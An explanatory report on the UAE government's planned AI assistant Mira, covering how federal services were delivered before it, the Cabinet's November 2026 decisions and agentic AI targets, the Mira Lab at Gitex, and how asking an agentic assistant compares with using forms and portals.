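# Mira and the UAE's plan to put all federal services behind one AI assistant

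## How did people use UAE government services before Mira?

Mira is an AI assistant through which the UAE government plans to deliver its national services. People will tell it what they need in ordinary language, and it is meant to deal with the ministries for them. The government presented Mira on 23 November 2026 but has not yet opened it to the public. It plans to do so in stages from March 2027, according to *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services* (Saseendran, 2026).

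Most of the services behind Mira existed before it, and nearly all of them were already online. Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary general of the UAE Cabinet, told an audience at Davos in 2025 that 99 per cent of government services were "digitally transformed", according to The National's *Moving early on AI put UAE at front of digital race* (2026). But people had no single place to use them.

### Which services are federal

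The UAE is a federation of seven emirates: Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain, Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Each has its own ruler and government, and the federal government has separate ministries and authorities. The constitution divides responsibilities between the two levels. According to the UAE Government's summary in *The Federal Government*, Article 120 gives the federation exclusive power to make and carry out the law on nationality, passports, residence, education, public health, defence and foreign affairs, among other subjects. Article 121 gives it exclusive power to legislate on further subjects, such as labour relations and company law. Article 122 leaves everything else to the emirates. Rulers may also hand functions to the federation, and local governments may later take them back, as the UAE Government notes in *The local governments of the seven emirates*.

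The federal government handles passports, the Emirates ID (the identity card that every citizen and resident must hold), most residency matters, public schools and federal hospitals. The individual emirates handle parking, road tolls, buses and tenancy contract registration.

Residency is awkward because two bodies apply the same federal law. The Federal Authority for Identity, Citizenship, Customs and Port Security (ICP) handles visas for six of the emirates, while Dubai has its own General Directorate of Residency and Foreigners Affairs (GDRFA). The UAE Government's *Track visa application and validity* (2026) therefore gives separate instructions for Dubai and the other emirates. GDRFA manages residence visas in Dubai, but ICP still issues residents' identity cards, according to Dubai.ae's *Residency, Passport and National ID*.

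Responsibility for schools is similarly divided. A federal body, the Emirates Schools Establishment, runs public schools across the country, and the federal Ministry of Education sets general guidelines for private ones. The UAE Government's *Regulatory authorities of K-12 education* also lists local education authorities in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Sharjah. According to the government's *Private schools in the UAE*, the local authorities license private schools in Abu Dhabi and Sharjah, while the ministry licenses them in the other five emirates, including Dubai, where the local authority inspects them.

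The federal health ministry works alongside Emirates Health Services, a federal body that provides treatment (UAE Government, *Health authorities*, 2025). Abu Dhabi and Dubai also have their own health regulators.

### Counters, websites and phones

Government service counters date from the 1970s. At Mira's launch, Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, recalled that Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, used to visit service centres to see what stood between customers and staff. Saseendran reported that Sheikh Mohammed once ordered the removal of the doors that separated them.

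According to the UAE Government's *ICT in government* (2025), the first federal electronic service was the eDirham, a payment card introduced in 2001. More services followed on the websites of individual ministries. In May 2011 the government opened a national portal, government.ae, meant to give access to federal and local services in one place, according to the UAE Government's *About this portal*.

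On 22 May 2013 Sheikh Mohammed gave federal entities (the ministries and authorities of the national government) two years to put their services on mobile phones. On 22 May 2015 he announced that 337 priority services from 41 federal entities were available on phones, an overall conversion rate of 96.3 per cent. Thirty-two of the entities had reached 100 per cent and nine had reached between 90 and 99, according to the UAE Government's *UAE mGovernment initiative*. These figures measure how many priority services were available, not how many people used them or finished what they had started.

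The UAE Government's *Press kit* describes mobile government as a complement to the websites, so each entity now had a site and often an app. The government also released an app, UAE Government Apps, to collect the other government apps in one place.

Two later projects tried to bring services together. One was the portal, which took the shorter address u.ae in 2019, as Gulf News reported in *UAE gets first ever single letter government domain*. The government had expanded its plan for the portal from an entry point to a platform, and expected people to get more than 90 per cent of services through it by 2023, according to its page *Unified Digital Platform (UDP)*. In practice, u.ae has worked largely as a directory. A user searches for a service, filters by entity or by federal and local level, and presses "Start Service". The portal may then redirect the user to the website of the entity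 responsible, according to the UAE Government's *U.ae User Guide* of 2026. There, the user fills in the entity's own form and follows its rules.

The other project was UAE Pass, the national digital identity for citizens, residents and visitors. Smart Dubai, then the emirate's digital agency, launched it with the federal telecommunications regulator on 16 October 2018 (Smart Dubai, 2018). It succeeded an earlier login, SmartPass. With one account on a phone, people can log in to government and many private services, sign documents with their legal identity attached, and keep digital copies of official papers. Registration used to take 20 minutes and require a trip to a service centre. Since the app added facial recognition, registration has taken less than five minutes and required no trip, according to the UAE Government's *The UAE Pass app*. By July 2026, UAE Pass had more than 12 million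 registered users (Aletihad, *World Economic Forum recognises UAE PASS as global digital government model*, 2026).

By the early 2020s, residents could use one login for almost all government services, but those services were spread across many platforms. Some emirates had each gathered their own services into a single app. Abu Dhabi's app, TAMM, offers more than 1,150 services, according to the emirate's Department of Government Enablement (DGE).

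### U-Ask, the chatbot that answered questions

The u.ae portal had a chatbot from 2018, but it followed fixed rules and could do little outside them. The Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA), the federal regulator that runs the portal, replaced the chatbot with U-Ask. The first phase opened to the public on 25 May 2023, according to *ENACT Case Study UAE U Ask*, which TDRA wrote for ESCWA, a United Nations regional commission.

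U-Ask used ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. ChatGPT is built on a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Unlike with the old chatbot, users could phrase a question any way they liked. They could write "my wife is joining me from Manila, what do I do?" without knowing that the service is officially called an entry permit or a family residence visa.

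When U-Ask launched, it gave information in Arabic and English, such as the requirements of a service, as Arab News reported in *UAE launches AI-powered chatbot for government services* (2023). It can now translate its answers into more than 30 languages. TDRA has since added the same kind of assistant to other government portals, as Zawya reported in *TDRA provides generative AI on government portals aligned with DLS 2.0*.

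U-Ask most likely guided people to the right service but left them to complete the application themselves. In 2023 TDRA kept the two functions separate. U-Ask provided information, and people logged in with UAE Pass to use some 3,000 transactional services. The UAE Government's official description of July 2026, *U-Ask*, mentions connections to UAE Pass and other government systems, and says the platform helps people complete transactions "more easily". But the function it describes is still to answer questions and guide users to the relevant service. The 2026 user guide to the portal also presents U-Ask as a way to find information.

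There is little evidence of how well the chatbot worked, and it comes from the team that built it. Their entry in a collection of public-sector innovations, OECD OPSI's *U-Ask*, reports over 100,000 queries in a quarter and an "acceptance rate" of 99.7 per cent, without explaining what counts as acceptance. The u.ae portal had 2 million visits in May and June 2023. The periods may not match, but it looks as though most visitors never asked the chatbot anything. The team also admitted that users tended to prefer a Google search. TDRA did, however, use the questions people asked to find and fill more than 200 gaps in the portal's content.

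The government also links U-Ask to an estimated 11 million fewer visits to service centres. That estimate covers digital government initiatives in general, and there is no way to tell how much of the reduction is due to the chatbot.

### What the 2025 figures count

The standard figures for how much people use digital government in the UAE come from the Cabinet's 2026 review of its 2025 results. They appear in the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The 2024 figures come from an official report that Al Jundi summarised in *UAE ranks first globally in telecom infrastructure, digital government framework, digital content*.

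| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital transactions | 173.7 million | More than 308 million | Transactions by federal entities; the Cabinet gave no definition |
| Digital services | 1,419 | 1,633 | Different federal services on offer, whether or not anyone uses them |
| App downloads | 26.3 million | 15.8 million | Downloads of federal government apps, not people or active users |
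| Website visits | 131.5 million | 88.5 million | Visits to federal websites, not visitors |
| Satisfaction | 91% | 92% | In 2025, customers of priority services only |

All of the 2025 figures cover federal entities only, though some reports, including one in The National, attribute them to "government entities" without the word federal. They cannot include Dubai's services, because the emirate's Roads and Transport Authority alone counted more than 628 million digital transactions in 2025, according to the Dubai Media Office, which is twice the federal total.

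The 308 million is the hardest number to interpret, though the 2024 report gives examples of what such a total includes: 13.2 million work permit applications, 8 million employment contract transactions, 5.2 million tax transactions, 4.7 million Emirates ID renewals and 4.2 million payments of traffic fines. Those add up to only about 35 million, or a fifth of that year's 173.7 million.

Some of these transactions may not involve a person at a screen. In 2025 the head of ICP said the authority completed over 7 million transactions a day, 5 million of them through digital links with 292 other public and private bodies, UrduPoint reported in *Digital Readiness Retreat Discusses Future Government Digital Models*. At that pace ICP would pass the federal total for all of 2025 in about six weeks, so the Cabinet and ICP plainly define a transaction differently.

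That also makes the growth hard to interpret. Transactions rose by 77 per cent in a year when website visits fell by a third and app downloads fell by 40 per cent. The published figures are consistent with several explanations. People may have kept using apps they already had, government systems may have exchanged more data automatically, or the counting method may have changed.

Sources also differ on the number of services. According to the UAE Government's *Information and services*, the government's catalogue has 1,913 federal digital services, of which 1,669 are transactional and 188 have priority status. The Cabinet's figure of 1,633 is close to the transactional count, so it may leave out purely informational services, though this is a guess.

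If the catalogue's figure of 188 is right, the 92 per cent satisfaction score covers roughly one federal service in ten, and the government has concentrated its effort on those services. A customer survey would also tend to miss people who gave up before finding the right service, and a single assistant would matter most for them.

### What stayed difficult

When officials presented Mira, Mohamed bin Taliah, an assistant minister of Cabinet affairs, said that people would no longer need to remember which entity provides a service or understand the different requirements involved, and that the assistant would prepare and present the documents. These remarks imply that users have had to do all of this themselves.

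It can be hard to know which government entity to use. A family that moves from Sharjah to Dubai switches from ICP to GDRFA for visas, still uses ICP for identity cards, and deals with a different regulator if the children attend a private school. Mistakes can cost money. A person who renews a residence visa too late is fined 50 dirhams (about 14 US dollars) a day, according to *UAE residence visa renewal guide* (Nayeem, 2026).

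Search tools have the same problem. *UAE GovTrust Scope Filtering Gains and Routing Failures* (Mihajlovic, 2026) tested how well search methods could match questions to short descriptions of 22 UAE services. Many of the questions named two places, only one of which decided whose rules applied. If a car with Dubai plates passes a toll gate in Abu Dhabi, the driver needs Abu Dhabi's toll system. A standard method that combined keywords with similarity of meaning put a relevant service first for 47 of 72 questions. For the other 25, the top result came from the wrong jurisdiction. When the search was restricted to the right jurisdiction, the number of correct first results rose to 69. The test is small and the questions were deliberately written to invite this mistake, so real users would not necessarily see the same failure rate, but it does show why a better search box on u.ae would not have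 been enough.

UAE Pass lets people request digital copies of official documents and share them with whoever needs them, which is an improvement on paper. But when a document comes from one government entity and goes to another, the user still sends information that the state already holds. No official figure shows how often this happens. The federal Zero Bureaucracy programme, a campaign to cut steps and paperwork, targets the same burden.

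### From answering to acting

The government's proposed remedy is agentic AI, AI that carries out a task in several steps by using other software. A large language model usually interprets the request and selects the next step. The system is agentic because it can also act, for example by looking up a record, filling in a form or sending an application.

A foreign resident of Dubai whose visa expires next month might type "I need to renew my visa". An assistant that only answers questions would list the required documents and the fee, and link to GDRFA. The resident would then have to log in, upload the documents, complete the form, pay, and check back later. An agentic assistant would instead confirm the resident's identity, fetch the details that government entities already have, and fill in the application. It would ask the resident to approve the application and pay, and would then submit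 it and report the outcome.

The second kind of help saves far more work. But while a resident can check an answer before acting on it, a wrong application may already be with the authority by the time anyone notices. English versions of the Arabic announcements sometimes call this technology "assistive AI", which makes it sound closer to U-Ask than it is.

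## What did the UAE approve in November 2026?

The government committed itself to Mira on two days. On 23 November 2026, Sheikh Mohammed announced a new form of government services to federal officials. On 25 November, the Cabinet told ministries what to do about it. News reports often treat the two as one event. For example, the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's report on the Cabinet meeting, *Mohammed bin Rashid: Our goal is for the UAE government to be the fastest* (2026, in Arabic), quotes Sheikh Mohammed as having approved the new services "today" in front of 1,000 officials, but those words come from his post two days earlier.

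### The announcement of 23 November

The government held the first event at Expo City Dubai. Sheikh Mohammed then wrote on X that he had approved "the new form" of UAE government services in front of the federal government's 1,000 most important officials, according to Al Bayan's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves the new form of UAE government services* (2026, in Arabic). He said an AI assistant on the phone of every citizen, resident and visitor would be the single interface for all government services. It would coordinate with the relevant entities, identify the user, and supply the user's official documents at any hour.

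His examples were a parent asking how a child is doing at a public school, a patient tracking appointments and talking to a doctor by phone, an investor renewing contracts, a pensioner asking about a pension, and a citizen renewing a passport or identity card. Some of these only involve looking up a record. Renewing a passport is much harder for an assistant to arrange because it requires an authority to accept an application and issue a document.

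Al Bayan's *Mohammed bin Rashid: Our goal is a government that provides the best services globally* (2026, in Arabic), a longer official account, describes Mira's role more carefully. Mira will help people find the right service, check their data, confirm the request and complete the transaction, but "according to the requirements of each service". That wording allows for services in which the law still requires a person to appear or an official to decide.

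### The Cabinet decisions of 25 November

Two days later, Sheikh Mohammed chaired a Cabinet meeting. Gulf News published the state news agency WAM's English report on it as *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge Agent 'Mira'* (2026). According to the headline, the Cabinet approved Mira, but Sheikh Mohammed himself said, in both English and Arabic, that ministers "reviewed" the plan to roll it out.

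The choice of verb probably makes little practical difference, because Sheikh Mohammed instructed all federal entities to connect their services to Mira on timelines approved by the Cabinet, so a ministry cannot simply opt out. He also directed officials to form executive teams to speed up the work. In *H.H. Sheikh Mohammed directs task force to 'accelerate work'*, the Dubai radio station TAG 91.1 called these teams a single "task force", which is easy to confuse with the task force that has run the wider AI programme since April.

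The Cabinet also adopted a strategy for agentic AI and approved FedAI, the shared national platform on which federal entities are to build and run AI agents. According to WAM's report in Gulf News, the strategy aims to:

- move 50 per cent of government operations, services and procedures to models supported by agentic AI;
- train 80,000 federal employees;
- run at least 90 per cent of the government's agentic AI on its own secure infrastructure;
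- at least halve the time that government operations and the drafting of strategies take;
- improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent.

Anyone with the records could check the training target, but the accuracy target is much harder to interpret. If a ministry already gets 95 per cent of its decisions right, accuracy cannot rise by 90 per cent. The target may instead mean 90 per cent fewer errors, which would cut the error rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. WAM gave no baseline or method of measurement. None of the five targets directly measures how many people who ask for a service get it.

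At the same meeting, the Cabinet expanded the federal government's financial policies to include a section on buying AI. It also approved a national plan for handling cyber crises and a "zero trust" security policy. Zero trust generally means that systems check every request for access, even one from inside the government's own network.

### Where the 50 per cent target came from

Sheikh Mohammed announced the target in April 2026, seven months before Mira's launch. The government would move 50 per cent of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The deadline is April 2028 if counted from the announcement. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and deputy prime minister, oversees the programme, and Al Gergawi chairs the task force that carries it out.

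Under the April plan, the government will assess ministers, directors general and entities during the two years on their ability to adopt the change and how fast they do it. That gives ministers a strong reason to connect services early and less reason to hold back a service that is not ready, although the plan provides for a phased rollout based on continuous assessment of performance and impact.

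It is unclear what the 50 per cent is a percentage of. In April it covered "sectors, services, and operations", and in the November strategy "operations, services and procedures". By December officials referred only to services and operations. If the government published a list of its services, someone could count half of them, but counting operations would first require deciding where one ends and the next begins.

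The description of the technology has changed too. In April, Sheikh Mohammed spoke of AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". The November strategy refers to models "supported by" agentic AI, which could include a system that prepares a file for an official to approve. The government may have scaled back its plans for autonomous AI, or the difference may just be one of translation.

The 50 per cent target is also separate from the plan for Mira. Officials want every federal service to be available through Mira by the end of 2027, several months before half of government work is due to run on agentic AI. If both plans stay on schedule, staff and older software will still process some of the requests made through Mira, so a person could make a request in a minute and still wait days for the result.

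Al Gergawi said at the launch that Mira followed an October statement in which Sheikh Mohammed set out a new direction for government services. Saseendran reported the remark without details, so it is hard to tell whether Sheikh Mohammed had already decided on a single assistant by then or only on the general idea.

### Will Mira be the only way to get a service?

Some Arabic headlines of 25 November went further than Sheikh Mohammed's posts. Early that day, the newspaper Aletihad reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs a Cabinet meeting* (2026, in Arabic) that the Cabinet had reviewed the launch plan. About five and a half hours later, it published *Cabinet chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid approves "Mira", the government personal assistant* (2026, in Arabic), whose full headline also called Mira "the unified and exclusive platform" for UAE government services. Sky News Arabia's *Cabinet chaired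 by Mohammed bin Rashid approves "Mira"* (2026, in Arabic) had almost the same headline. Both outlets used the same phrase, so it probably came from an official Arabic release.

"Unified" fits what Sheikh Mohammed had said about one interface, but "exclusive" appears neither in his posts nor in the passages about Mira in WAM's English report. Taken literally, "exclusive" would mean that people could get federal services only through Mira, and that the government would close the ministries' apps, websites and service centres. It could also mean something narrower, for example that Mira will be the only official assistant of its kind and that ministries should stop building separate apps for the public.

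No official appears to have explained the word in public or given a date for closing any app, website or counter. The literal meaning cannot apply in March 2027, because most services will not be on Mira yet and people will need another way to reach them. The Cabinet's order also required entities to connect their services, which they can do without shutting down existing channels. In December, Emirates Health Services was still showing its own virtual assistant, Amal, alongside Mira.

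The narrower meaning therefore looks more likely, at least for 2027. After that, the government could close the apps one by one without announcing a general policy, since a ministry will have little reason to pay for a separate app once every service runs through Mira. Service centres would probably be harder to close, because some people have no suitable phone and some cases need a person.

### When the services will arrive

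Bin Taliah said at the launch that Mira will start in March 2027 with a priority group of services, including residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare. Others will follow in phases, and the government aims to have all its services on Mira by the end of 2027, according to Saseendran.

Sheikh Mohammed said after the Cabinet meeting that Mira would be available from March to everyone who uses UAE government services. That doesn't mean Mira will handle every service by then. Two of his own examples, the pensioner and the investor, fall outside the areas that bin Taliah listed for March. Unless the government adds pensions, a pensioner may be able to open Mira in March but still have to go elsewhere to ask about one.

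The end-of-2027 date is less firm than the March date, which Sheikh Mohammed has announced himself several times. Bin Taliah mentioned the later date as an aim, and Al Bayan, covering the same event, reported only that the range of services will widen gradually.

The aim is also demanding. The Cabinet counted 1,633 federal digital services in 2025. To connect them all between March and December, entities would have to add more than 160 a month on average. Service bundles, which join several services into one procedure around a need such as opening a factory, would reduce the number of separate conversations, but entities would still have to connect every service in the bundle.

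Whether the ministries can meet the date depends largely on what officials count as connected. They probably can if Mira only has to recognise a request and open the right form, but having it complete the transaction would take far more work. The u.ae portal was also meant to become a single platform and still sends many users to other websites, so Mira could fall short too.

### Visitors and emirate services

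At the launch on 23 November, Sheikh Mohammed explicitly included visitors among Mira's users, while Al Gergawi called it an assistant for all citizens and residents. The priority areas for March mostly concern people who live in the country, and officials have not named any service meant mainly for visitors. A tourist with a rental car might want to pay a traffic fine through Mira, but traffic fines are not on bin Taliah's list for March.

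The November decisions cover only federal services. The Cabinet gave its order to federal entities, and "UAE Government" in these announcements means the federal government. Parking, road tolls and tenancy contracts therefore stay on the emirates' own apps for now, though the federal government could add some of these services to Mira later. In April the Cabinet approved a policy on sharing service data that covers federal and local entities as well as private companies, according to the Dubai Media Office. But a data-sharing policy does not commit an emirate to offering its services through Mira.

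Residence visas are on the list for March, but nobody seems to have said publicly whether Dubai residents will be able to renew theirs through Mira then. Officials have presented the renewal of residence permits on Mira as a service of ICP, and in Dubai GDRFA handles renewals instead. The omission is important because visa renewal is one of the most common reasons for foreign residents to deal with the government.

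### Which documents are public

Nearly everything known about the decisions comes from Sheikh Mohammed's posts, WAM's reports and officials' remarks at events. These sources establish that the Cabinet gave the orders and roughly what it ordered.

The government does not appear to have published the launch plan that the Cabinet reviewed, the timelines for each entity, the full agentic AI strategy or a complete list of the services due in March. The timelines matter most because, without them, nobody outside the government will be able to tell in mid-2027 whether a ministry is late or is not due to connect until December.

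Officials quickly started preparing the ministries. By 30 November, Al Gergawi had attended a workshop on their readiness, according to Al Bayan's *Workshop to speed up government entities' readiness for Mira* (2026, in Arabic).

### The Mira Lab

The best available clue to what Mira will offer is the "Mira Lab" that the government opened in December 2026 at Gitex Global, a technology fair in Dubai. Twenty-seven federal entities took part, according to *UAE launches Mira Lab at Gitex Global* (The National, 2026). Visitors could talk to Mira, try some of the services and give their opinions.

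Al Bayan's *UAE government launches "Mira Lab" at Gitex 2026* (2026, in Arabic) listed 15 of the entities and the main services they showed. The table's last column compares these services with the areas bin Taliah named for March.

| Entity | Service shown at the lab | In an area named for March? |
|---|---|---|
| ICP | Renewal of passports, Emirates IDs and residence permits | Yes |
| Ministry of Higher Education and Scientific Research | Registration at universities and colleges | Yes |
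| Ministry of Education | Attestation of school certificates | Yes |
| Emirates Health Services | Appointment booking and the virtual assistant Amal | Yes |
| Ministry of Health and Prevention | Renewal of health professionals' licences | Unclear, since it serves staff rather than patients |
| Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation | Issue and renewal of employment contracts | No |
| Ministry of Interior | Payment of traffic fines | No |
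| Ministry of Family | Cards for people with disabilities | No |
| Ministry of Community Empowerment | Inflation allowances | No |
| General Pension and Social Security Authority | Registration of an insured person | No |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Digital attestation of documents | No |
| Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology | A bundle of 13 services for industrial investors | No |
| Ministry of Economy and Tourism | Professional licences for chartered accountants | No |
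| Ministry of Energy and Infrastructure | A bundle for registering and licensing private boats | No |
| Ministry of Climate Change and Environment | Import of protected animals and plants | No |

The lab covered much more than the five areas, so the first phase may be larger than bin Taliah's summary suggested, or some entities may have shown services that will not be ready until later in the year. Al Gergawi said the lab would help entities prepare for the first phase in March, but he did not promise that the phase would include everything shown.

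The services also differ widely in difficulty. For a traffic fine, Mira has to find the fine, show the amount and take the payment. An inflation allowance depends on whether a household qualifies, and a mistake could cost a family money it needs. For the industrial bundle, Mira has to keep 13 services in order within one procedure. Handling the fine well at the fair would be weak evidence that Mira can handle the other two.

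Bin Taliah said the lab would let government teams measure how efficient and easy to use the services were. The teams also asked visitors whether the procedures were clear, how fast the services were, and whether they met visitors' needs. This feedback can reveal a confusing question or a missing step. But the visitors chose to attend a technology fair, so they are probably more comfortable with an AI assistant than the average person renewing a residence permit.

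*UAE government launches "Mira Lab" during Gitex* (2026, in Arabic), a WAM report carried by the news site 24, gives no results from the lab. It also doesn't specify whether visitors used their own records or sample data, or whether a ministry received and approved any of their requests. If they used sample data, visitors could judge how well Mira understood a request for a new passport, but not whether ICP would have issued one.

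## How does asking Mira differ from using an app or portal?

On an app or portal, people find the right service themselves and do most of the paperwork. With Mira, they are meant to state what they need and leave most of that work to the government. Ali Al Marri, head of the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, told Al Bayan that Mira would move this responsibility to the government "gradually". Passport renewal is a good example for comparing the two, because Sheikh Mohammed used it at the launch and ICP showed it at the Mira Lab.

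### Renewing a passport today

A citizen in Fujairah whose passport expires in May, for example, has to know that ICP renews passports, or look it up on u.ae, which directs her to ICP. She logs in with UAE Pass, selects passport renewal from ICP's services, completes the form, attaches whatever ICP asks for, pays the fee and waits. If ICP finds a problem with the application, she has to notice the message and fix the problem.

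Al Marri described the old way of getting a service in much the same terms. Some of this is easy for a passport, though, because one authority handles the whole request and already holds the old passport's details.

### The same request through Mira

Officials have described parts of this process in different speeches and statements. The other steps below are inferred from how AI agents usually work.

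1. She tells Mira that her passport runs out in May. (Announced.) Sheikh Mohammed said people would talk to Mira in their own simple language, according to Al Bayan.
2. Mira works out that she needs ICP's passport renewal service. (Announced.) The official account of the launch in Al Bayan includes this step.
3. Mira confirms who she is. (Partly announced.) Sheikh Mohammed said Mira would know the user but did not explain how. UAE Pass is the obvious method.
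4. Mira fetches her records. (Announced.) Bin Taliah said it would draw on information that government entities hold, Saseendran reported.
5. Mira checks whether she can renew. (Inferred.) For example, a lost passport may need a different procedure.
6. Mira shows her the details it is about to send. (Partly announced.) The official account mentions a review of the data, but not who does it.
7. She confirms the request and pays. (Confirmation announced, payment inferred.) The Interior Ministry showed the payment of traffic fines at the lab, so Mira can presumably take a passport fee too.
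8. Mira submits the application to ICP. (Announced.) Officials have said repeatedly that Mira will carry out transactions as well as answer questions about them.
9. Mira tracks the application and tells her if ICP needs anything else. (Inferred.) Al Marri expects people to stop chasing their own applications, but he was commenting on the project rather than announcing a feature.
10. She receives the passport. (Partly announced.) Sheikh Mohammed said Mira would supply people with their official documents. That could mean digital copies, but a passport is a booklet, so somebody still has to deliver it or hand it over.

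The review and confirmation matter most to her, but the official wording doesn't make clear who does them. The Arabic text says Mira will help the user complete the steps of a service, "including reviewing data, confirming requests and completing transactions". This could mean that she checks the details and approves them, or that Mira checks them and then confirms to her that it has sent the request. The first reading is more likely, since the sentence is about helping a person through the steps. It is also safer, because she could catch a wrong delivery address before ICP receives it. Bin Bishr (2026) stressed in *Mira is a milestone* that people should control their AI agents, and she would exercise that control at this point in a passport renewal.

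Mira could check the applicant's records against the published rules, but ICP would still decide whether to issue the passport. If Mira found her eligible and ICP did not, she might pay for an application that ICP then rejected, and she would need to reach someone there who could resolve the problem. Al Marri listed human oversight and a way to contact staff among the conditions for Mira's success, but officials do not appear to have said when Mira will pass a case to a person.

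### What changes for the user

| | App or portal | Mira, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Who must know the responsible entity? | The user | Mira |
| Who gathers the documents? | Mostly the user | Mira, where the government already holds them |
| Who coordinates between entities? | Often the user | Mira |
| Which language does the user need? | One that the service offers | The user's own |
| When does the service start? | When the user applies | When the user asks, or sometimes before |

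Some of these changes depend on using existing records rather than on conversation. If ICP's app filled in a citizen's details from those records, so that she only had to check them and pay, it would save her nearly as much work as Mira.

Apps that combine many services, such as Abu Dhabi's TAMM, already remove some of the searching. Dubai's equivalent, DubaiNow, offers 380 services, according to Bin Bishr. Residents can use these apps to pay bills and renew vehicle registrations, but they still have to find the service they want within the app, which gets harder as the list grows.

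Merging services can save far more time than changing how people ask for them. The Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology merged 15 services and cut some transactions from five days to five minutes, according to Al Bayan. The newspaper presented this as a model of what Mira could achieve, but it attributed the saving to the merger. It also said the change saves about 14,600 working hours a year, roughly the time of seven full-time employees, which is useful but modest for a ministry. Only some transactions dropped to five minutes, so the average saving is unclear.

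Mira could offer a choice of languages that a merged form would not. Bin Taliah said people would be able to deal with the government in their own languages. U-Ask can already translate its answers, but a person who reads an answer in Malayalam may still have to fill in a form in English or Arabic. Mira is supposed to take the request in Malayalam and handle the rest.

That makes the review harder to get right. ICP would presumably still receive the application in Arabic or English, so the applicant would be approving a translation of what Mira sends. If Mira misunderstood her, the Malayalam version might look correct while the application was wrong. This is less likely with names and dates copied from official records than with an explanation in her own words, such as why she needs a replacement document.

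### A harder case: residency for a newborn

A passport renewal involves one authority, which already has the applicant on record. A foreign couple who have a baby in Sharjah face a longer process. The hospital records the birth, and a health authority issues the birth certificate. The parents then get a passport from their own country's consulate. They use those documents to apply to ICP for the baby's residence permit, and ICP also issues the identity card.

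Today the parents have to know which application comes next, copy the details from one to another and keep track of the deadlines, all with a new baby at home. Each application may be simple on its own, but a delay or mistake in one holds up the others.

Mira could help more here than with the passport. The parents might write "we had a baby on Tuesday, what do we need to do?" and Mira could list all the steps in order. It could fetch the birth certificate once the health authority had issued it, look up the parents' residence permits, and prepare the baby's application. Mira would have to keep the case open, perhaps for weeks, while the family waited for the consulate to send the baby's passport, and then continue once it arrived.

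All of this is inference, although it fits what officials have promised in general terms. Sheikh Mohammed said Mira would coordinate with all the entities concerned. According to Al Bayan, Sheikh Mansour wrote that government entities should work together to complete people's transactions with the least time and effort. Bin Taliah named residency as one of the areas for March 2027, but the main services Al Bayan listed from the lab covered residence permits only for renewal. Renewal starts from an existing record, which a newborn doesn't have until somebody creates one.

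The consulate is a bigger obstacle because it belongs to another country, and the UAE Cabinet cannot order it to connect to Mira. The parents would probably have to collect the passport themselves and photograph it for Mira. If the baby's name were spelled differently on the passport and the birth certificate, Mira could point out the mismatch, but the parents would have to get one of the documents corrected.

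If the same family lived in Dubai, they would need the residence permit from GDRFA and the identity card from ICP. Unless Dubai connects GDRFA to Mira too, Mira might be able to arrange the identity card but have to send the parents elsewhere for the permit, which they need first. The parents would again be coordinating between two entities, which Mira is supposed to do for them.

An Emirati baby is a simpler case for the government, even though the family also needs a passport, because UAE authorities issue all the documents. In principle, one request could cover everything. The parents would still have to choose a name and check its spelling in Arabic and English.

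### When the government starts the service

A proactive service is one that the government starts, using data it holds, before the user asks. Officials have made such services a central part of the plan. Al Bayan reported that Al Gergawi spoke at the lab of moving from services people request to services that understand and anticipate their needs. An editorial in the UAE newspaper The National, *The Mira app is an investment in time itself* (2026), described the government's target as predicting people's needs and meeting them before they arise.

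"Proactive" can mean very different things. When a citizen's passport is close to expiring, Mira could send her a reminder, prepare the application for her approval, or renew the passport without asking. Bin Taliah said Mira would "proactively process service requirements", which may only mean that it will collect the documents without waiting for the user to list them. Officials do not seem to have named a service that Mira will complete before anyone asks for it.

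Preparing the renewal application looks like the best option for a passport. ICP knows the expiry date, so it can tell when to start, but it doesn't know the holder's plans. She may be about to travel on the old passport, or may still need a foreign visa in it. Similarly, someone whose residence permit expires next month may be leaving the country for good. In both cases, asking first would prevent an unwanted renewal.

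The birth of a child is a stronger case for acting early. Once a hospital records a birth, the health authority knows the family will need more documents. For an Emirati baby, the government could prepare all of them and ask the parents to supply the name and check the details. For a foreign baby, it could prepare the residence application but would have to wait for the passport.

None of this requires a conversation either, since ICP could text a link to a completed form. Mira would add the chance to reply "yes, but send it to my office" or "why do I need this?" and continue from there.

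### Is a conversation better than a form?

The best argument for conversation is that people know their own situation better than they know the government's list of services. If a man says his wife is joining him from Manila, Mira can ask where the couple live and skip the questions that don't apply. With forms, people often have to go through the same long list of questions as everyone else, or choose the right form before they begin.

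Conversation also suits people who find reading or typing difficult, if they can talk to the assistant aloud. Sheikh Mohammed referred to users speaking to it, but "speaking" could include typing.

But a form shows people what they can choose. Suppose the citizen from Fujairah writes "renew my passport" when the passport is damaged. A menu that listed renewal next to replacement might make her consider which one she needs. Unless Mira asked about the passport's condition, the citizen would have no reason to mention the damage. Likewise, she couldn't ask for faster service or a different delivery address if she didn't know those options existed.

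This matters more when money is at stake, as with the inflation allowances shown at the lab. If a family asks Mira for one allowance and also qualifies for another, they depend on Mira to mention the second, whereas they could notice it themselves on a web page that listed both. Mira could do better than a web page because it might be able to check the family's records, but it could also leave families unaware of support they are entitled to.

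Forms are also easier to check and correct. All the answers are in one place, empty fields are visible, and the applicant can change one answer without going back over the rest. In a chat, the same details may be spread over several screens. People can also see roughly how much of a form is left, whereas in a chat more questions can always follow.

Conversation and forms probably work best together. Mira could use conversation to find the service and deal with questions, then show a completed form for the applicant to check, with buttons to correct, approve or cancel. Officials have not said clearly whether it will do this. The official launch account describes a "direct conversation" with the user, and the announcements do not appear to mention forms or buttons. They do say that Mira will help with reviewing data, which would be awkward without showing the data on a screen.

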